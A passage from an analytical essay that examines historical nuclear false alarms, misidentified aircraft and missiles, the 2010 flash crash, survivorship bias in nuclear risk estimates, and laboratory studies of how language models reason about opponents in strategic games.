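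Technicians installed software to catch a repeat of the fault and ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. They reproduced it on 6 June, but the software failed to stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater do not. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), also places the alarm below that level.

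A third alarm, on 28 May, had lasted only six seconds. Brown told Carter that the three incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing data. A Pentagon talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), notes that SAC would now raise its readiness only after NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or SAC received data directly from the sensors. This made a needless alert less likely but left the bombers less time to escape.

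### Petrov and the five missiles, 1983

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked correctly but the computers behind them produced false warnings. The sensors themselves were at fault on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the heat of rocket engines and the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five long-range missiles. Such missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the warning in the first few of those minutes, before ground radars could be expected to detect anything.

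Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, gives two reasons why Petrov treated the alarm as false. Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and little tested.

Stanislav Petrov's first reason for judging the 1983 alarm false was that a rational enemy would not begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The size of the two arsenals supported this reasoning. The United States had about a thousand long-range land-based missiles, each with at most three warheads, so five missiles could have carried no more than 15 warheads against roughly 1,400 Soviet missile silos. The assumption of rationality favoured restraint in this case, but that same year the Soviet Union was using its VRYAN model to infer danger from American strength.

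Petrov's conclusion also depended on what he thought a rational attacker would want. Soviet planners feared a strike on the few leaders who could order retaliation, and five missiles might have been enough for that. But a rational attacker would have done better to launch them from a submarine near the coast, because they could arrive much sooner than missiles from the American Midwest and would leave the leaders less time to respond or escape. The reasoning is fairly sound, but it required knowledge of both sides' forces as well as the premise that Americans were rational.

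Petrov's distrust of the system was a stronger reason to doubt the warning than the small size of the reported attack, because it did not depend on assumptions about the enemy. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, the size of the attack would have made the warning more credible, but the system's newness would still have been a reason for doubt. A program could apply the rule about small attacks as easily as he did, but it would allow for sensor errors properly only if its designers had given it a realistic error rate.

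An officer using newer software may also find it harder to justify doubting a warning. Messmer points out that people often cannot reconstruct how a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, reached its result. Petrov at least knew of a specific reason to distrust his equipment.

Reporting the warning as genuine would not by itself have launched any missiles, although some accounts imply that it would have started a nuclear war. Petrov commanded no missiles and had no authority to order their use. His report would have gone up the chain of command, and the General Staff and perhaps the country's leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had less than half an hour before the supposed impact to decide what to do. In the meantime, the radars would probably have found no missiles.

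Nobody can say what the leaders would have done with those minutes. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) indicate that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. They might have been ready to believe a warning that an experienced officer had confirmed. Miles questions how frightened they were that autumn, and if they were less afraid, they may have been more sceptical of such a warning. The evidence supports the claim that Petrov stopped a false warning at an early stage and spared his superiors a decision they might have got wrong. It does not establish Messmer's stronger claim that he saved the world from nuclear escalation.

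They reprimanded him for not following protocol. An army has some reason to insist on protocol, since an officer who dismisses warnings on instinct could one day dismiss a real one. But if he must pass on every warning the computer gives, his judgement no longer protects anyone from the computer's mistakes.

### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected it. The rocket was larger than those usually launched there, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Such a missile could have reached Russia in roughly ten minutes. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

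The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase was a portable terminal that let him communicate with his commanders and authorise a nuclear strike. The Russians tracked the rocket for several minutes and saw that it was not heading for their territory. It fell into the sea near the Arctic islands of Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

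The Russians could not rule out an attack because they saw only one missile, as Petrov had when his system reported five. Like the lone missile in the case of Arden and Boria, this one could have been meant to blind the radars before the main attack, so assuming a rational enemy could support alarm as well as restraint. The missile's direction was better evidence because the Russians could use it without guessing anyone's purpose.

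Of the five alarms, only this one activated the equipment through which a head of state could order a launch. Yeltsin did not necessarily come close to giving the order, however. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and no other missiles appeared. Public knowledge of the case rests largely on Yeltsin's own remarks and what Russian officers later told journalists and researchers, with nothing comparable to the American memos and inquiries of 1979 and 1980. Yeltsin may have had political reasons to publicize the incident while his war in Chechnya was going badly.

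### Did the checks work?

The officials responsible for the American system were reassured by how its failures were handled. Brown told Carter in 1979 that people and procedures had corrected the errors before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the incidents of June 1980 had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had correctly judged the false data. An opinion piece on the defence website Warrior Maven calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". It relies on the senators' finding that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, but their 1980 report cannot show whether anyone did so later.

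Scott Sagan, a political scientist, made the best-known case against this optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures in complex systems. When many parts interact in ways nobody fully understands, and one failure leads quickly to the next, accidents will sometimes happen even if everyone is careful. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add more parts that can interact.

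Three American false alarms in 1979 and 1980 began with something meant to make the system more reliable. In November 1979, the false attack warning came from software for testing the system. On 3 June 1980 it came from messages that checked the communication lines, and on 6 June from an attempt to find the earlier fault. Similarly, NORAD's separate display protected NORAD from the bad data but also prevented its staff from seeing what the other posts saw.

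Sagan also argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that nervous officers might have launched the bombers, or done something worse, if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or severe political tension. He thought that defence officials avoided considering such possibilities by blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, and so learned less than they should have.

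Later events give each side some support. NORAD fixed the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, and Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that later failures of the warning system had not triggered alert measures. But GAO testified in 1985 that false events had not stopped and that computers at NORAD and other commands still processed data differently.

Both sides could accept that the checks worked in the known cases, but they disagree about whether they would work in a crisis. Suppose three checks each miss one false alarm in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same false alarm one time in a million. If fear during a crisis makes two of them miss half of all false alarms, the chance rises to one in 400. Hart and Goldwater's evidence came from peacetime, when officers had no other reason to expect an attack, so it cannot show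 how much the checks would weaken in a crisis. Blair also argued that when American planners added an option to launch during an attack to their war plans, they weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was certain or had already happened.

Better software would remove only some causes of false alarms. The software Agahi describes for filtering out false missile tracks might have prevented the 1960 alarm caused by the Moon. It would have done little to prevent the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the sensors correctly detected no attack but false data entered the system further along.

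### What survival can show about the yearly risk

People can study false alarms only in a world where none has yet caused a nuclear war. This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed. If the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent since 1960, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 52 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 94 per cent. Historians who reached 2026 would find no accidental nuclear war in the record in either case, and might be equally reassured.

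By the usual rules of evidence, the absence of nuclear war so far is some evidence that the risk has been low, because war is less likely when the risk is low. Some philosophers object that people learn little from the absence of a catastrophe they could not have survived. This objection is strongest for events that would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, so its absence is at least weak evidence that the risk has not been very high.

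A similar bias affects the stories of individual alarms. None of these cases involved a real attack, so everyone who rejected a warning was right. The cases therefore cannot establish that human judgement is reliable. They also cannot show how officers behave when a false alarm gets past every check.

Secrecy further distorts the sample of known false alarms. According to the National Security Archive, false warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, remained almost unknown for many years. The Soviet record probably has larger gaps. But people tend to exaggerate the alarms that become famous, as the different versions of the 1979 alert suggest.

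All this helps explain why published estimates of the yearly risk vary widely. The absence of war since 1960 cannot narrow them much. Even if the risk had been 4.4 per cent every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war would have been 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this record alone can rule out yearly risks above 4.4 per cent, but it cannot distinguish 4 per cent from 0.01 per cent.

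Researchers often split the path to war into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. The engineer Martin Hellman did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) for a crisis like the one over Cuba. He estimated the chance of such a crisis at about 2 per cent a year, the chance that it would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a risk of full-scale war of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two probabilities, which nobody can measure.

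Estimates also differ because they cover different events. Hellman's figure is for war that grows out of a crisis, whether or not a false alarm is involved. An estimate for false alarms alone must start with how often serious ones occur, and the American count depends on which alarms are treated as serious. There were 147 conferences about possible threats in 18 months, four threat assessment conferences, and no missile attack conferences. An analyst who starts from the 147 conferences must assume a tiny chance that any one alarm leads to war, and one who counts only missile attack conferences has no past cases to work with.

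The steps may also not be independent. Suppose that two serious false alarms occur each year, that the superpowers are in a grave crisis 1 per cent of the time, and that leaders would launch in response to 1 per cent of false alarms during a crisis. If crises and alarms are unrelated, the yearly risk is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.02 per cent. But forces on alert move more aircraft, switch on more equipment and test more of their links, so false alarms might be ten times as frequent in a crisis. Frightened leaders might also be ten times as likely to believe them. With both changes, the risk becomes about 2 per cent a year.

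## Real acts misread by people and automated systems

Most of the false alarms in nuclear early warning were reports of missiles that did not exist. In other incidents, radar detected a real aircraft or missile approaching, and the people watching had to decide what it was and who, if anyone, had sent it deliberately. In 1962 and 2022, a nuclear-armed state saw a rival's aircraft or missile cross its border by mistake and did not retaliate. In 1988 and 2003, crews using automated air-defence systems shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them.

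### A spy plane over the Soviet Union, 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, US Air Force Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska to the North Pole. The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* describes this as a scheduled flight to collect debris from Soviet nuclear tests. On the way home, Maultsby made a navigation error and entered Soviet airspace over Chukotka, the region opposite Alaska.

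Three days earlier, Strategic Air Command had gone to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest American alert. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this made Khrushchev believe that the United States was preparing to attack the Soviet Union itself. Soviet air defences then detected an American military aircraft from the direction of the Pole. It could have been a bomber, a scout seeking targets before an attack, or a plane that had lost its way. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

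ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* reports that a first group of Soviet fighters pursued the plane for about 300 miles until they needed fuel, and that others from Anadyr then took over. Maultsby was gliding 14 miles above the ground with his engine off to save his last 12 minutes of fuel. Fighters of that time could not climb that high, so their failure to shoot him down is poor evidence of restraint.

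The reason Soviet leaders did nothing more is harder to establish. They may have reasoned that a rational attacker would have sent many bombers, and would hardly have turned the first one back towards Alaska. But this is a reconstruction, and the published accounts describe Maultsby's flight and the reaction in Washington much better than any discussion in Moscow.

The Americans were better informed but slow to use what they knew. The National Security Archive (2008) reports that the US Air Force could follow Maultsby's route because it was intercepting Soviet air-defence communications. According to History News Network's (2008) summary of research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, the plane was missing over the Soviet Union for an hour and a quarter before the Air Force told Kennedy or his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Until then, the people who could have explained the mistake to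 Moscow did not know about it, and the hotline between the two capitals opened only the following year. Meanwhile, American fighters took off to escort Maultsby home. Sagan found that these fighters carried nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles because of the alert, so the rescue could have looked to the Soviets like a second, more threatening act.

### A missile fired by accident, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It hurt nobody but damaged a wall in a residential area roughly 125 kilometres inside the country, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The Vibes' *India sacks officers over accidental missile launch into Pakistan* (2022) describes the missile as unarmed, which Pakistan could not have known while it was in the air.

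Pakistan's military said the next day that its radars had detected the object inside India, seen it turn towards Pakistan and tracked it until it crashed about seven minutes later. Bloomberg reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because an early assessment suggested something was wrong. If the report is right, the evidence may have resembled Petrov's, since there was one missile, no second wave and no obvious target. Pakistan also had a crash site without an explosion. Daily Times attributes the calm on both sides to the lack of casualties, which was luck. The launch would have been just as accidental if the missile had hit a house instead of a wall.

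India took two days to give its first public explanation. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) says that on 11 March the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Pakistan therefore had to decide how to respond before India had publicly admitted the mistake. The two governments had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles.

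An Indian inquiry later attributed the firing to human error instead of a malfunction. In August, the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them (NDTV, 2022). According to a later court filing, described in The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, a convoy was about to move the missiles by road for an inspection. Its commander had not made sure that his crews unplugged the combat connectors, which still linked the missiles to a junction box. India had refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. The Express Tribune's *India fires three officers over missile fiasco* (2022) could not establish whether India gave Pakistan the findings before publishing them.

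Quantal response models assume that people make a mistake less often the worse its consequences would be. They are poorly suited to errors such as forgetting to pull a plug, because nobody in the convoy was weighing the consequences of a war when the missile launched.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracks many aircraft at once and displays the data on the crew's consoles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was exchanging fire with small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

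Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), he compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew said and reported, and found large differences.

| | Ship's tapes when the first missile left | Ship's report to its superiors that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
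| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signals | One civilian code, 6760 | A military code, 1100, and a civilian code, 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | None recorded by the sensors | F-14 fighter |

Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and its makers had never claimed that it could. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The F-14 label came from a separate device that reads the coded signals aircraft transmit to identify themselves. Its operator selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the plane, but the device kept taking readings from around the airport because he had to move the area it read from by hand. It probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the crew accepted it.

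The reports that the plane was descending are harder to explain. A petty officer called them out repeatedly in the last minute, although his own console showed a climb. Two navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress fits the data to a story they already believe. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have mixed up range and altitude. The senior air-defence officer passed the warning to the captain without checking his own console, and the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

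Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives the computer a larger part in the error. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131, and the shared system adopted that number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending to its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline gives this account some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator briefly selected 4474, which was by then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, the system measured every aircraft accurately, but its reuse of the track number made it easy to ask about the wrong one.

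### A plane that had to have a purpose

The crew's assumptions about Iran made these errors easier to believe. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's findings that the captain had every right to suspect a link between the aircraft and the boats until someone proved otherwise. Such a suspicion resembles forward induction, because it treats a surprising coincidence as part of a plan. It had some basis, since Iran had sent up fighters during a naval battle in the same waters that April, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

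Once the crew suspected an attack, however, hardly anything the airliner did could count as evidence that it was harmless. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might transmit a civilian code as camouflage and might prefer to fly inside a commercial air corridor. Fogarty noted that an F-14 could fly with its radar off, and that even an airliner could be on a suicide mission. These points are true, but signs that are equally consistent with peace are not evidence of an attack, as with the blood drives on the KGB's list.

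For example, if an attacker never answers a warning and a busy airline pilot fails to answer nine times out of ten, the plane's silence raises the odds of an attack by only about a ninth. Fogarty thought that the pilot probably was not monitoring the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them.

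Background rates gave conflicting evidence of danger. Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986. But American ships had issued 150 challenges in the month before, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so that record could make a crew overestimate the danger from an ordinary departure.

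Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs for establishing that an aircraft is not hostile. His superiors disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had less than five minutes from first hearing of the threat. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

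David Carlson, captain of the Sides, judged the plane more accurately with less advanced equipment. He pointed his missile radar at it and saw no reaction, whereas a fighter would probably have reacted. According to Cox, he concluded that it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. According to Fogarty, he judged it no threat partly because the F-14 had limited ability to attack ships. On Fogarty's account, Carlson held his fire partly because he considered what a sensible attacker would use, while suspicion of a plan contributed to the other captain's decision to fire.

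Another check failed because it was not independent. Before firing, the Vincennes's crew asked the task force commander for his agreement. He had no usable live data, so he relied on the crew's statement that the aircraft was an F-14, agreed, and told them to warn the aircraft first. Afterwards the Pentagon disciplined nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that it promised to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests.

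People on both sides then looked for a purpose behind the accident. Cox describes American rumours that Iran had used the airliner to hide a fighter, or had filled it with people who were already dead. He writes that Iranians still believe the United States shot it down deliberately. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq within three weeks, and some historians think it did so partly because it believed the Americans were entering the war. If so, mistaking an accident for a deliberate act helped lead Iran to make peace, much as Arden gave way to the Borian fleet when it took the fleet's sailing to be deliberate.

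### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, according to the US Army (2004). The software itself made the wrong classification, whereas on the Vincennes people misread data that were largely right.

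According to the UK Ministry of Defence, before the crew fired at the Tornado, their screen wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They read the display correctly and sent the electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. The track met all the criteria for such a missile, so they fired, as their rules allowed.

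Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists among the causes the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the wide criteria programmed into the batteries' computer. A copy of the inquiry summary, in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, explains that the criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought that narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better. The batteries' settings thus defined the enemy very broadly, and the batteries had no model of the enemy's aims.

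The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Links to other radars were poor, so a battery could be "very much alone". According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had weakened.

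The number of friendly flights made even rare errors dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four such mistakes, and nearly a third of the 13 tracks it classed as missiles would have been friendly. In the war itself, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which fits the 18 per cent error rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

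The same automation did well against its intended targets. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A crew facing dozens of missiles could not have examined each track carefully, and the board thought the design would suit such an attack. But it said the war in Iraq was different, and it recommended giving operators more control. People can misclassify targets too. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

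Aegis tracked objects and Patriot compared their movements with a list of criteria, but neither system inferred an opponent's goals. Their failures are direct evidence about misclassification and short decision times, but only indirect evidence about the assumption that an opponent is rational. The Vincennes case is the most relevant to that assumption because officers on the ship reasoned about Iranian intentions. A program doing this reasoning for them could have received the same mistaken report that the aircraft was an F-14.

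### Trading programs and a five-second pause, 2010

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, which faced people or their aircraft, automated systems in the American financial markets reacted to one another on 6 May 2010, and prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In a reconstruction published that September, staff of the two federal market regulators traced the fall to a large fund's program, which was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) on a day when investors were already nervous.

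The regulators found that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the last 14 seconds before trading stopped, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each program was following its own instructions, and together they could produce a crash even if none was designed to cause it.

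At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's safeguard automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the official account, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery began while the sale that had supposedly caused the crash was still under way. This suggests that the interaction between the programs did more damage than the sale alone would have.

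One event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. The market regulator's figures, reported by FIA, show that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2.45. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. The cause is also less settled than it seemed in 2010. The regulators had ruled out market manipulation, but in 2015 the American authorities accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with orders he did not intend to carry out.

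Patrol ships firing at each other every few seconds could fall into a similar loop, but they would be much harder to stop. The exchange had authority over everyone who traded there, and a trader who waited five seconds risked only money. Arden and Boria have no such authority above them, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would have to believe that the other's weapons would also stop.

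## Laboratory tests of machine players against imperfect people

In a laboratory game, researchers can change a machine player's opponent, keep everything else the same, and calculate the exact payoff of each choice. Accident reports cannot show what a system would have done against a different opponent, but these games can show when assuming a rational opponent helps the machine and when it makes the machine lose. The stakes are a few pounds at most, so the results may not carry over to a war.

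### Why zero loses the guessing game

In the guessing game, which economists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two-thirds, wins. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so a rational player picks no more than that. If everyone knows this, nobody should pick more than two-thirds of 67, which is about 44, and the same argument then rules out everything above 30. If players may choose fractions, not just whole numbers, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero.

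Real people pick numbers well above zero. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in 1995, their average was 36.73. Suppose 17 such students play against a program that assumes perfect rationality and therefore picks 0. The students' numbers add up to about 624, so the average of all 18 is 34.7, and the target, two-thirds of that, is 23.1. Any student who picked a number from 1 to 46 is closer to the target than the program, whose best choice would have been 24.

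In the level-k model, each player reasons a limited number of steps about what others will do. Level-0 players pick without thinking about anyone else, and their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. A level-2 player would have done very well against Nagel's students. A level-10 player would have picked 1 and done about as badly as the program, because it would have reasoned much further than the students did.

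With only two players, the program could tie but never lose by choosing zero, because the target is always nearer to the lower number. Arden had a similar guarantee in the convoy game, but here adding a third player removes it.

### What language models guess

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues recreated 16 versions of the game from five earlier studies of people. They described the human opponents to five language models and asked each model for its number 50 times per version. The table gives the average guesses in four versions, each with 18 players. The "best guess" column uses the same calculation that gave 24 for Nagel's students.

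| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

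The models mostly guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play more sophisticatedly than people do and expect more sophisticated opponents. But a lower guess is not necessarily a mistake, since anyone who knew the students' average would also have guessed below it. By that standard, GPT-4o guessed well against Nagel's two-thirds group, and Claude was almost exactly right against the one-half group. Four of the five models guessed too high against the economics students. Only Llama regularly came close to the program that picks zero.

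The models also adjusted their guesses to their opponents, which a model that assumed every opponent was perfectly rational would not have done. Alekseenko and colleagues made six comparisons in which theory or earlier experiments predicted the direction of the change, such as lower guesses against conference audiences than against students. All five models changed their guesses in the predicted direction in all six. Gemini's guesses averaged 24.9 against people who had scored low on a test of careful thinking and 0.4 against people who had scored high.

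The cause of the adjustment is less clear. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so a low guess against experts could be a prediction of how experts would play or an imitation of an expert. The wording also affected the guesses. In one version with students, Llama's average guess was 17.8 when the researchers rephrased the rules with synonyms and zero when they presented the same game as a television show.

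Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, found that model players reasoned less deeply than people in earlier experiments, at levels 0 to 1. In the two-thirds game, those levels would mean guesses between about 33 and 50. Over repeated rounds, the models approached the equilibrium in a similar way to people. By contrast, Kader and Lee estimated that models trained to reason used about three steps of reasoning in a related game, compared with fewer than two for people.

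Differences between models may explain much of this disagreement. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of several sizes in Nagel's two-thirds version. The smallest averaged 53, worse than a level-1 player, and the largest averaged 17.7. Whether researchers find that language models reason more or less deeply than people therefore depends heavily on which models they test.

Models do not move towards the equilibrium in every game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) compares 15 studies of models and people. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people, although a rational player who cares only about points would always defect. Teo suggests that models can reproduce textbook solutions to famous games from their training data without working them out. If so, good play in the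 guessing game is weak evidence of how a model would treat an opponent in an unfamiliar situation.

Software errors can also produce false results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* rechecked its own benchmark against the raw responses and found that it had recorded default values as if the models had chosen them, and had scored one game against the wrong equilibrium.

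### Working out an opponent from its past moves

A warning system usually has to infer how well its opponent reasons from what the opponent has done. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested this kind of inference with four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They redesigned familiar games so that each depth of reasoning led to a different move and the models could not rely on recalling a published answer.

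In one of these games, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that amount. Asking for 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24 points, and asking for 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 70. Level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

When the researchers told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, every model was within one level of the right answer at least 80 per cent of the time in every game. When the researchers instead gave the models 30 of the opponent's past moves, the share of exactly right answers varied by game, even with the most predictable opponents, from 80–91 per cent in the game of requests to less than 3 per cent in a bargaining game.

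When the models faced the simplest opponents, their written reasoning correctly identified that the opponent was not thinking strategically at all, but they then chose a move several levels too deep. Against a player who asks for 70, the right request is 68, which earns 92 with the bonus. A model that asked for 62 would miss the bonus and earn only 62. A program that treats a blunder as a clever plan makes a similar mistake, but these models had recognised the simple opponent and still did not act on that knowledge. The opponents were computer-generated, however, and Zhang and Sarkar relied on another language model to read the reasoning.

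Older models had similar trouble in rock-paper-scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) matched six of them against two simple programs, each of which chose its next move by a fixed rule based on its last result. Against the first program, people finished an average of 2 wins ahead and the models 4.5 ahead. Against the second, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and the models 6.4 behind. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, finished 20 behind.

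A player who assumed a rational opponent and chose at random in the equilibrium proportions would, on average, have scored as many points as either program. The models trailed the second program in both points and wins, so they were neither playing the equilibrium nor exploiting a predictable opponent.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, proposes that each model reasons to a fixed depth, which depends on its size and does not change during a game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes under many combinations of settings. In one game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put in a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. People usually give about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them, and did not hold back tokens in the last round,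 when nobody could punish them for it.

This working draft covers one family of fairly small, older models. The models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested did change their guesses to suit the opponent, so reasoning depth is not completely fixed. The evidence fits the narrower claim that models adjust better to a written description of an opponent than to the opponent's behaviour. In a crisis, such a model's choices might depend heavily on how the prompt described the adversary.

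### Predicting what people will choose

A machine player can guess well in a game while holding a wrong belief about people, so it helps to ask for the belief directly. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 gambling problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $12. The gamble has the higher expected value, $6, but many people prefer the certain $5.

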